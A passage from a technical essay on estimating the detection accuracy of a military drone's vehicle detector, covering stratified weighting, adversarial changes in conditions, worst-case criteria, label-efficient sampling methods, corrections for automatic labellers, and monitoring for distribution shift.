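where aᵢ is the detection rate in stratum i and wᵢ is that stratum's share of the vehicles the drone will meet. The weights add up to 1. The table also gives the standard error, √(Σ wᵢ²aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)/nᵢ), for 50 independent passes in each stratum.

| Profile | Day, no net (95%) | Day, net (85%) | Dusk (60%) | Weighted detection rate | Standard error |
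|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 80.0% | 3.0 points |
| First campaign | 70% | 20% | 10% | 89.5% | 2.5 points |
| Second campaign | 20% | 30% | 50% | 74.5% | 3.8 points |

All three rates come from the same 150 passes. If the contract requires 80%, the detector meets the requirement in the first campaign but not in the second.

### How much a wrong weight matters

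Suppose the true share of stratum i is wᵢ but the analyst uses wᵢ + δᵢ. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the errors δᵢ add up to 0. The estimate is then wrong by

Σ (wᵢ + δᵢ)aᵢ − Σ wᵢaᵢ = Σ δᵢaᵢ

If the analyst assigns a share d of the vehicles to stratum i when they belong in stratum j, the estimate is off by d(aᵢ − aⱼ). Counting 10% of the vehicles as daylight vehicles without nets when they appear at dusk makes the estimate 0.10 × (95 − 60) = 3.5 points too high. Misassigning the same share between the two daylight strata changes the estimate by only one point.

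If a share d of the vehicles is in the wrong stratum, the error in the overall rate is at most d times the gap between the rates of the best and worst strata. That gap is 35 points, and half of the vehicles change stratum between the first campaign and the second, so the two overall rates can differ by at most 0.5 × 35 = 17.5 points. They differ by 15 points.

The profile therefore matters only to the extent that results differ between conditions. A detector that found 80% of vehicles in every condition would not need one. If a team finds large differences, it should spend time on the profile, for example by asking units when and where they would fly. If the differences are small, flying more passes would be more useful.

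The mix inside a stratum also matters, as it did with the two types of tank. If the enemy puts a net over every vehicle at dusk, the dusk rate drops to 40% and the second campaign's rate drops from 74.5% to 64.5%, although the share of vehicles at dusk has not changed.

### Reporting a range

Nobody knows the shares before a war, but planners can often give limits. Suppose they expect 20–70% of the vehicles by day without nets, 20–30% by day with nets, and 10–50% at dusk. Testers can find the highest possible average by giving the best stratum as much weight as the limits allow, and the lowest by doing the same for the worst stratum. Here the two extremes are the averages for the first and second campaigns, so testers would report a detection rate of 74.5% to 89.5%. With 50 passes in each stratum, adding 95% margins for sampling error widens this range to about 67–94%.

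A buyer may find such a wide range unhelpful, and a break-even point is often easier to use. If the daylight vehicles keep the proportions of the first campaign, the average rate by day is 92.8%, and the overall rate stays at or above 80% if no more than 39% of the vehicles appear at dusk. A commander may not know whether the share at dusk will be 15% or 25%, but he probably knows whether it will be under 39%.

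### One figure or a rate for each condition

The operational test office prefers a separate rate for each condition because, as Gilmore told the Navy, an average can hide a condition in which the system fails.

A single overall figure has practical advantages. A contract needs a criterion that both sides can check, and the decision to start full production is yes or no. The National Research Council noted in 1998 that requirements seldom explained how to treat different scenarios, and that evaluators often took them to mean an average. It also noted that operational tests are usually too small to make each scenario's result a separate objective. With 160 passes split evenly over 16 cells, the standard error for a single cell is four times that of the overall average.

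The council's example was a missile with a required hit rate of 0.80. Testers could measure that rate as an average weighted by each scenario's frequency and military importance. If a vehicle at dusk matters three times as much as one by day, the first campaign's weights become 58%, 17% and 25%, and the result falls from 89.5% to 84.6%. Because it includes importance, the new figure reflects the army's priorities and no longer estimates the share of vehicles the drone will find.

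Writing an average into a contract also affects what the developer works on, because a developer paid on the average would first improve the condition where the system already does best. In the first campaign, raising the rate for daylight vehicles without nets from 95% to 99% adds 2.8 points to the average, whereas raising the rate at dusk from 60% to 80% adds only 2.

A similar dispute arose over the Army's plan for the first operational test of its Stryker armoured vehicles. According to the National Research Council's *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation*, the plan assigned runs to missions and environments roughly in proportion to expected use. The council's panel wrote that such a test might confirm that the Stryker met its criteria but would reveal less about where the vehicle helped most. In the first phase of the study, the council had observed that this approach also kept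 testers from adding runs in environments where earlier tests had found problems. The panel recommended assigning runs by the principles of optimal design instead of expected use, testing under more extreme conditions than troops would typically face, and splitting the test into a learning stage and a confirming stage.

The drone example supports the panel. If the team flies its 150 passes in the first campaign's proportions (105, 30 and 15), the standard error for that campaign is 2.3 points, only slightly better than the 2.5 points from flying 50 passes in each stratum. For the second campaign, the standard error is 6.6 points, compared with 3.8 from the equal split, because only 15 passes were at dusk. The next section explains how to choose the number of cases in each stratum when labels are scarce.

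The panel had to accept the Army's mission profile as given. It was unsure whether the test should also have varied conditions such as temperature, building density or the state of the roads.

### Thousands of small strata

Three strata are crude, since the detection rate can vary a great deal within each one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, took the opposite approach and divided the input space into very small cells. Most of the team worked at the University of Liverpool, and two members were from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. Their formula is the same weighted average, applied to errors:

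λ = Σᵢ Opᵢλᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate inside that cell.

The method finds the smallest distance between two examples with different labels and makes the cells smaller than that, so that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. It estimates Opᵢ with kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded data point with a small, smooth bump and adds the bumps together to estimate how inputs are distributed. It then draws random points in each cell, counts the network's errors and adds up the results, weighted by Opᵢ.

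Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells (250 × 250). They estimated an error rate of 0.49%, although the network got 1.8% of its test set wrong. The two figures should be close if the data represent use, as the method assumes. One possible cause of the gap is that the method labels cells without data by a majority vote of the network's own outputs, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell is counted as making no errors there.

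The method depends on several other assumptions:

- the recorded data are a random sample from use;
- inputs are spread evenly within each cell;
- the data show correctly how far apart the classes are;
- the network does better than guessing in every cell;
- the errors in all the estimated rates and weights are independent.

Zhao and colleagues conceded that the first assumption often fails, because developers tend to collect balanced data so that a network learns every category. They also considered independence hard to justify. The published 97.5% upper limit relies on independence and is less than a thousandth of a percentage point above the estimate. The weights for neighbouring cells come from the same smooth map and will tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is probably much larger.

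They did point out that the weights can be improved using only unlabelled data, such as records from an earlier system or a simulation, because the weights are estimates of how often each kind of input occurs. The drone's team could use footage from units already flying similar drones, if those units fly where the new drone will.

Images have too many dimensions to divide into a full set of cells, so the researchers compressed them with a variational autoencoder, divided its latent space into cells and examined only the most probable ones. For CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs, examining 23,000 cells at 6.7 seconds each took about 43 hours of computing. The estimated error rate was 23.4%, compared with 8.5% on the ordinary test set. The method also tests slightly altered copies of images, which easily misled this network.

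Zhao and colleagues suggested assuming that the component always fails in the cells they could not examine. The drone's testers could assume the same for kinds of vehicle missing from their test. If the examined cells hold 99% of expected use, this adds one percentage point to the measured part of the error rate. The resulting upper limit is sound if the profile of expected use is right, but it cannot show that the error rate is below 1%. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) includes this kind of estimate in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and derives requirements for the component from safety targets for the whole system.

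### An opponent who chooses the conditions

All these calculations treat the profile as fixed, even when it is unknown. That is reasonable for weather, which does not depend on what the drone can see. But an enemy who learns that the detector finds 95% of vehicles by day and 60% at dusk will move more of them at dusk. The National Academies' *Glossary and Acronyms* defines operational effectiveness as the ability to perform a mission "in the face of the expected threat, including countermeasures". A profile taken from earlier campaigns leaves out any countermeasures that the new drone provokes.

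The enemy can change its tactics only so far, because moving only at dusk slows an advance and an army may not have enough nets. Suppose that in the first campaign the enemy can shift at most 30% of its vehicles from daylight without nets to dusk. The detection rate falls from 89.5% to 79%. If the enemy also puts nets on every vehicle at dusk, the rate falls to 71%. Testers can estimate such limits by asking officers who plan attacks how they would respond to the drone and what they would have to give up with each response.

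Some of the ways an enemy might respond to a system don't appear on any list. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Squad X programme to give infantry squads AI and autonomous systems as partners. DARPA (2019) described a field test of two such systems with US Marines at Twentynine Palms, California. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) summarises an episode from the programme that Paul Scharre, an Army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst, recounts in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. The Marines needed only a day to work out how to evade a system meant to identify human beings.

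According to Business Insider's account of the book, the engineers spent six days with the Marines improving the system. Eight Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and another walked up holding branches from a fir tree. The robot detected none of them, according to the Inquirer's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*.

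This was a game, so it gives no useful estimate of how often the robot would miss real infantry. The published accounts don't compare the eight players with Marines who approached normally on the same day, and the players had spent most of a week around the robot. Their tactics would also have failed against a human sentry. But a profile of expected use built from the first six days would have given a moving cardboard box a weight of zero, so reweighting the results could not have revealed that the robot would miss one. The engineers could have added boxes to the training data, but the Marines could then have tried another tactic.

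### Average case and worst case

If the enemy chooses the conditions, the team could judge a detector by its worst stratum instead of its average. Using the worst stratum can change which detector the army buys. The first detector below is the one from the earlier examples, and the second is an invented competitor.

| | Day, no net | Day, net | Dusk | First campaign | Second campaign | Worst stratum |
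|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 95% | 85% | 60% | 89.5% | 74.5% | 60% |
| Second detector | 85% | 82% | 78% | 83.7% | 80.6% | 78% |

On the first campaign's profile, the first detector is ahead by almost six points. On the worst stratum, the second is ahead by 18. Suppose there is a probability q that the enemy learns the weakness and moves everything into the worst stratum, and that otherwise the first campaign's profile holds. The two detectors are equally good when

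0.895(1 − q) + 0.60q = 0.837(1 − q) + 0.78q

which gives q = 0.24. An army that puts the chance above about one in four should buy the second detector.

The worst-case figure depends on how finely the team divides the conditions. The first detector's worst stratum is dusk, at 60%, but splitting dusk by nets lowers the worst rate to 40%. If the strata are narrow enough to isolate deliberately altered images, the worst rate is close to zero for almost any network and can't distinguish a good detector from a bad one.

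Chance also pulls the lowest result down. If the true rate were 80% in all 16 cells and the team flew ten passes in each, the lowest observed rate would be 60% or less about 87% of the time. Many adequate detectors would fail a worst-case requirement based on the lowest observed rate unless the team first flew more passes in the cells that looked weak.

A team also should not fly only the conditions it expects to be hardest. DOT&E called this approach to operational testing risky, because it confounds the conditions, as the Navy's rocket trials did.

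Cyber testers face a similar difficulty because their opponents constantly develop new attacks. *Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process* argues that the usual statistical measures of test coverage and power need some adjustment to account for evolving threats.

For the drone, the team could fly the planned matrix first, then show a vehicle company the results and give it a week to hide from the detector however it likes. The report should list the detection rate from that week separately and note how long the company had and what it knew. Averaging that rate with the matrix results would require a weight for how often the enemy will be that inventive, which the test doesn't measure.

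## Estimating field accuracy from few labelled cases

Once units are flying the drone, a few drones can record more vehicles in a month than a test team could park on a range in a year. But confirmed labels stay scarce, because a person has to find out what was really there. Learned radar detectors have the same problem. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) points out that the true label for an echo is generally unobservable in the field, so nobody can calculate the error rate directly from the recordings.

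Labels collected only for cases the detector has already marked can give a misleading estimate of its accuracy. If ground troops confirm only the vehicles that the drone's operator reports, and the detector marked all of them, its measured detection rate would be 100% however many others it missed. For sound classifiers, *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) notes that a biased choice of labelled cases biases the accuracy estimate, and that testers have to estimate the weights that would correct it. No weight can correct for missed vehicles that never enter the sample, so the team has to choose for itself which cases to check.

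Suppose scouts have logged 20,000 enemy vehicles that passed under the drones, recording when each one passed and whether it had a net. An analyst can find any logged vehicle in the video and check whether the detector marked it. The team has the resources for 300 checks and picks vehicles far enough apart in time and place to count as independent.

### Dividing 300 labels among three strata

The scouts' log gives the share of vehicles in each stratum. Suppose these are the first campaign's shares wᵢ, and the detection rates aᵢ are those from the range. The variance of the weighted estimate, the square of the standard error given earlier, is

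Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ, with σᵢ² = aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

where nᵢ is now the number of labels in stratum i. One more label in stratum i lowers this variance by about wᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ². If the reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the team would gain by moving a label there. At the best allocation the reductions are equal, so wᵢσᵢ/nᵢ is the same in every stratum. With n labels in total, this gives

nᵢ = n × wᵢσᵢ / Σ wⱼσⱼ, and a standard error of (Σ wⱼσⱼ)/√n

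Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

| Stratum | Share w | Detection rate | σ | w × σ | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no net | 0.70 | 95% | 0.218 | 0.153 | 168 |
| Day, net | 0.20 | 85% | 0.357 | 0.071 | 78 |
| Dusk | 0.10 | 60% | 0.490 | 0.049 | 54 |

The best allocation of the 300 labels gives a standard error of 1.58 percentage points. The standard error is 1.66 points with labels in proportion to the strata's shares (210, 60 and 30), 1.75 points with 100 labels in each stratum, and 1.77 points with 300 vehicles drawn at random regardless of stratum. The best allocation therefore needs about 19% fewer labels than the equal split to reach the same standard error.

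The gain is small because σ varies much less than the miss rate. The detector's miss rate is eight times as high at dusk as by day without nets, but σ is only 2.2 times as large. The stratum with the largest share also has the smallest σ, which moves the allocation closer to an equal split.

The gain is large when the team can separate easy cases from hard ones more sharply. Suppose it could sort the vehicles into an easy 90%, of which the detector misses 0.5%, and a hard 10%, of which it misses half. A random sample of 300 vehicles gives a standard error of 1.31 percentage points, while the best allocation, 168 easy and 132 hard, gives 0.66. Random sampling would need four times as many labels to match that precision.

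The formula requires the σ values before anyone has labelled the cases, so the team has to guess them from range tests or a small pilot sample. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the estimate weights each stratum by its share. If a pilot sample of 20 vehicles from one stratum contains no misses, the estimated σ is zero and the formula assigns that stratum no more labels. Setting a minimum number of labels for every stratum prevents this.

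### Sorting by confidence or by internal features

The network's confidence may indicate which cases are hard. A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it gives any label. For the drone's detector, the nearest equivalent is the highest score it gave any candidate box at the vehicle's position, including boxes that scored too low to be reported.

Conditioning means choosing the sample using a variable that predicts the network's mistakes, so that only the variation this variable leaves unexplained adds to the error of the accuracy estimate. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, tested this on networks that read handwritten digits, using the network's confidence as the variable. They put the 80% of images with the highest confidence in one stratum, the next 10% in a second and the last 10% in a third, and gave the strata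 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels respectively. For three well-trained networks, the variance of the estimate was 20–38% of that from random sampling, so 20–38% as many labels would give the same precision.

The researchers then swapped the labels of two digits in the training images, so that the network learned to call an 8 a 0 and the reverse. Its accuracy fell to about 79%, and the variance of the confidence method rose to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that of random sampling. Arithmetic explains most of this. If confidence said nothing about errors, the variance would be

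0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

times that of random sampling, because the largest stratum gets only a fifth of the labels. A network with swapped labels is confidently wrong, and a network that meets unfamiliar vehicles may be too.

Li and colleagues therefore preferred the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which should change less than its confidence when conditions change. They divided each neuron's output range into 20 sections and looked for a sample whose outputs fell into these sections in the same proportions as the whole pool's. Their algorithm starts with 30 random images, then repeatedly adds the best of 300 random groups of five. The accuracy estimate is the plain average over the sample. Across 20 experiments, some with blocked cameras, altered light or low-resolution images, the average variance was 38–71% of random sampling's. On ImageNet, 180 labels gave a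 standard error of a little over two points, against a little over three for random sampling.

### Picking likely failures and correcting for it

When a model is accurate, a random sample of its inputs contains few failures, so it gives engineers little to fix. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tried to find failures and estimate accuracy with the same labels. Their method, DeepEST, starts from a random image. It picks 80% of later images, on average, using weights that favour those likely to fail, judged by low confidence or by distance from the training data. It picks the rest at random.

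One test used a digit classifier with 99% accuracy, which got 95 of 10,000 images wrong. With 200 labels, the confidence version of the method found 45 of these failures on average, while random sampling found two. At a small sample size, 18 of 30 random samples contained no failures and so gave an estimated accuracy of 100%. A random sample of 50 labels would contain no failures about 62% of the time, or in about 19 of 30 samples.

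A sample that favours failures makes the model look worse than it is. Testers can apply the correction described earlier for adaptive searches in simulation, and here they know the selection probabilities because they set them:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ zᵢ/(Nπᵢ)

where zᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, N is the size of the pool and πᵢ is the probability of picking image i at each draw. An image with four times the average probability counts as a quarter of a case.

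The correction is right on average, but individual estimates can vary widely. Suppose the team labels 200 images and finds one failure among those the model was very confident about, which had a tenth of the average probability of being selected. That failure counts as ten and raises the estimated failure rate by five percentage points instead of half a point.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, saw such spikes when they compared eight sampling methods on eleven networks with 50 to 800 labels, in 33,000 runs. Six methods, including simple random sampling, estimated accuracy about equally well. The two exceptions were DeepEST and a method that first picked a group of images in proportion to its total expected failures. The methods differed much more in how many failures they found. With 200 labels and confidence as the guide, the averages were:

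| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 15 | 57 | 78 |
| Stratified by confidence | 38 | 79 | 109 |
| Probability proportional to lack of confidence | 70 | 107 | 144 |
| DeepEST | 81 | 109 | 136 |

Sampling cases in proportion to the model's lack of confidence found about two to five times as many failures as random sampling. Its accuracy estimates were usually no more precise, so finding failures is the better reason to use it.

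The comparison also weakens the case for matching the last hidden layer. Guerriero and colleagues write that this method never ranked among the best three for precision, although it came first in their own rankings for networks that predict steering angles. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the method's error for one of the three networks was larger with 800 labels than with 50. An unbiased estimate should improve with more labels, so the matching may introduce bias.

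### Letting a second model choose

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the model under test will go wrong. After each label, the surrogate can learn from the result and help choose the next image. Ideally, testers would pick images with probability proportional to their true loss. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and F of the N images are failures, each failure would have a selection probability of 1/F. A single label would then give the exact failure rate, F/N. Testers don't know the true losses, so they use the surrogate's predictions instead.

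The method never labels an image twice, so it needs a different weight. With a budget of M labels, the result of step m counts

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

times, where q is the probability with which the method picked that image. If every remaining image is equally likely, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. If the team labels the whole pool, M equals N and every weight is again 1. Kossen and colleagues also gave every image a minimum probability, to prevent the huge weights behind the spikes.

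Using several networks together as the surrogate required about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler image sets and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Using the tested model's own uncertainty was riskier. For a network trained on only 250 pictures of clothing, it did worse than random sampling, probably because such a network seldom assigns high uncertainty to its mistakes. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, worked best there because it made different mistakes. An operational team could train one on its own labels without access to the developer's network.

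*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapt these methods to language models. Kossen and colleagues measured their gains against random sampling, so the gains over a stratified average would probably be smaller. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) distinguishes the gain due to choosing cases well from the gain due to calculating the estimate better. A test team should try the stratified average first, since it needs no second model.

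### Correcting an automatic labeller

The drone's team could also have a larger network, too slow to fly on the drone, judge whether the detector marked each vehicle. It could label all 20,000 vehicles overnight, but it would make mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small number of human labels to measure those mistakes and subtract them:

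estimate = average automatic label on the unlabelled cases − average of (automatic label − human label) on the labelled cases

If the automatic labeller is too generous by ten points, both terms are too high by ten points and the error cancels. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the labeller is. A poor labeller costs precision, because the standard error is

√(σ²_d/n + σ²_f/N)

where σ²_d is the variance of the difference between automatic and human labels, σ²_f is the variance of the automatic labels, n is the number of labelled cases and N now the number of unlabelled ones. The cancellation requires that the human-labelled cases are a random sample from the same population as the rest, and that nobody trained the labeller on them.

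A tuning weight λ on the automatic labels limits the damage from a poor labeller. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. Setting λ = 0 removes the automatic labels, and λ = 1 gives the formula above. The two labellers below are invented. Each is checked on 300 vehicles, of which the detector found 88% according to human labels.

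| | Good labeller | Poor labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Says "found" when people say "missed" | 18 | 24 |
| Says "missed" when people say "found" | 6 | 36 |
| Rate it reports for the 300 | 92% | 84% |
| Rate it reports for the other 19,700 | 93% | 85% |
| Corrected estimate, λ = 1 | 89% | 89% |
| Standard error, λ = 1 | 1.63 points | 2.58 points |
| Standard error, best λ | 1.54 points | 1.85 points |

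Human labels alone give a standard error of 1.88 points. At λ = 1, the automatic labeller helps only if, roughly, it disagrees with people less often than the detector misses vehicles, so the labeller must be more accurate when the detector is.

Testers have to estimate the best λ from the same few labels, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that earlier guarantees that the adaptive method does no worse than human labels alone hold only for large samples. For normally distributed data, the automatic and human labels must have a correlation of at least 1/√(n − 2) before the method does better than human labels alone. That is 0.06 with 300 labels and 0.19 with 30. The poor labeller's correlation is 0.17, so it would improve the estimate slightly with 300 labels and make it worse with 30. Hits and misses are not normally distributed, so these thresholds are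 only a guide.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines the method with stratification. Suppose the drone's automatic labeller overstates the detection rate by one point by day and by 15 points at dusk. With the first campaign's shares, the right overall correction is 2.4 points, but if the team labelled 100 vehicles in each stratum and pooled them, it would subtract 5.7. Correcting each stratum separately and then weighting the results by their shares avoids this error. The derivation above still gives the best allocation, with σ now the standard deviation of the difference between automatic and human labels, so people do more of their labelling where the automatic labeller is least reliable.

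### When no failures appear

The 95% upper limit of about 3/n, used earlier for 160 passes, comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the detector passes all n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector misses none of n vehicles, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 vehicles without a miss, the limit is 1%. Supporting a miss rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 vehicles without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss. A good detector can easily fail such a test, since one with a true miss rate of 0.05% gets through 3,000 vehicles without a miss only 22% of the time.

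Choosing cases carefully does not get around this limit if nobody can predict the failures. In the earlier example with an easy 90% and a hard 10%, the allocation that gives the most precise average puts 168 labels on easy vehicles. If the system misses none of them, its miss rate among easy vehicles could still be as high as 1.8%, which would add 1.6 points to the overall rate. Random sampling would put about 270 labels there and, if the system again missed none, would limit the addition to one point.

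Automatic labels have the same limit. If they match the analysts' labels for all 300 vehicles, the estimated σ_d is zero, and the formula gives a 95% margin of about 0.4 points when the rate from the automatic labels is 93%. But the labels could differ for up to 1% of all vehicles. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide other versions of the method that do not rely on large-sample approximations, and a team that finds few or no disagreements should use one.

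### When the mix of targets changes

Every estimate so far describes the vehicles in one pool at one time. Suppose the team measures 89.5% in the first campaign, and then the enemy changes to the second campaign's pattern, with half its vehicles at dusk. If the rates within the strata are unchanged, the team can reweight its old labels by the new shares and get 74.5%. But the standard error rises from 1.6 to 3.6 points, because only 54 of the 300 labels were at dusk. An equal split, with 100 labels in each stratum, would give 2.7 points. Compared with that split, the allocation that was best for the first campaign lowers the standard error by less than 0.2 points there but raises it by almost a point in the second, so a team that expects the mix to change should stay closer to an equal split.

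Reweighting the strata cannot reveal a change inside one of them. Suppose the enemy brings in a new type of tank, which makes up 30% of the vehicles seen by day without nets, and the detector finds only 45% of them. The detection rate in that stratum falls from 95% to 80%, and the overall rate falls to 79%. The strata's shares have not changed, so the estimate from the old labels is still 89.5%. The automatic labeller may also make different mistakes on the new tank, in which case last month's correction no longer applies. Guerriero and colleagues warn that a sample chosen only to resemble past use is likely to overestimate accuracy after such a drift.

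Labelling a fresh random sample would reveal the drop. Assuming the old figure is exact, about 65 labelled cases would be enough to detect a fall from 89.5% to 79% with 80% power at 95% confidence. Detecting a three-point fall would take about 700. A team that runs such a test every week at 95% confidence has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on statistical bounds that stay valid however often the team checks the results. It combines a few true labels with many automatic ones, and reports earlier and more accurate warnings than methods that use only one kind. Monitoring without true labels requires assumptions about how well the deployed model's confidence matches its accuracy (its calibration). A new type of tank may break those assumptions,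 so the team should reserve some analyst time each week to label a random sample, including vehicles for which the detector reported high confidence.
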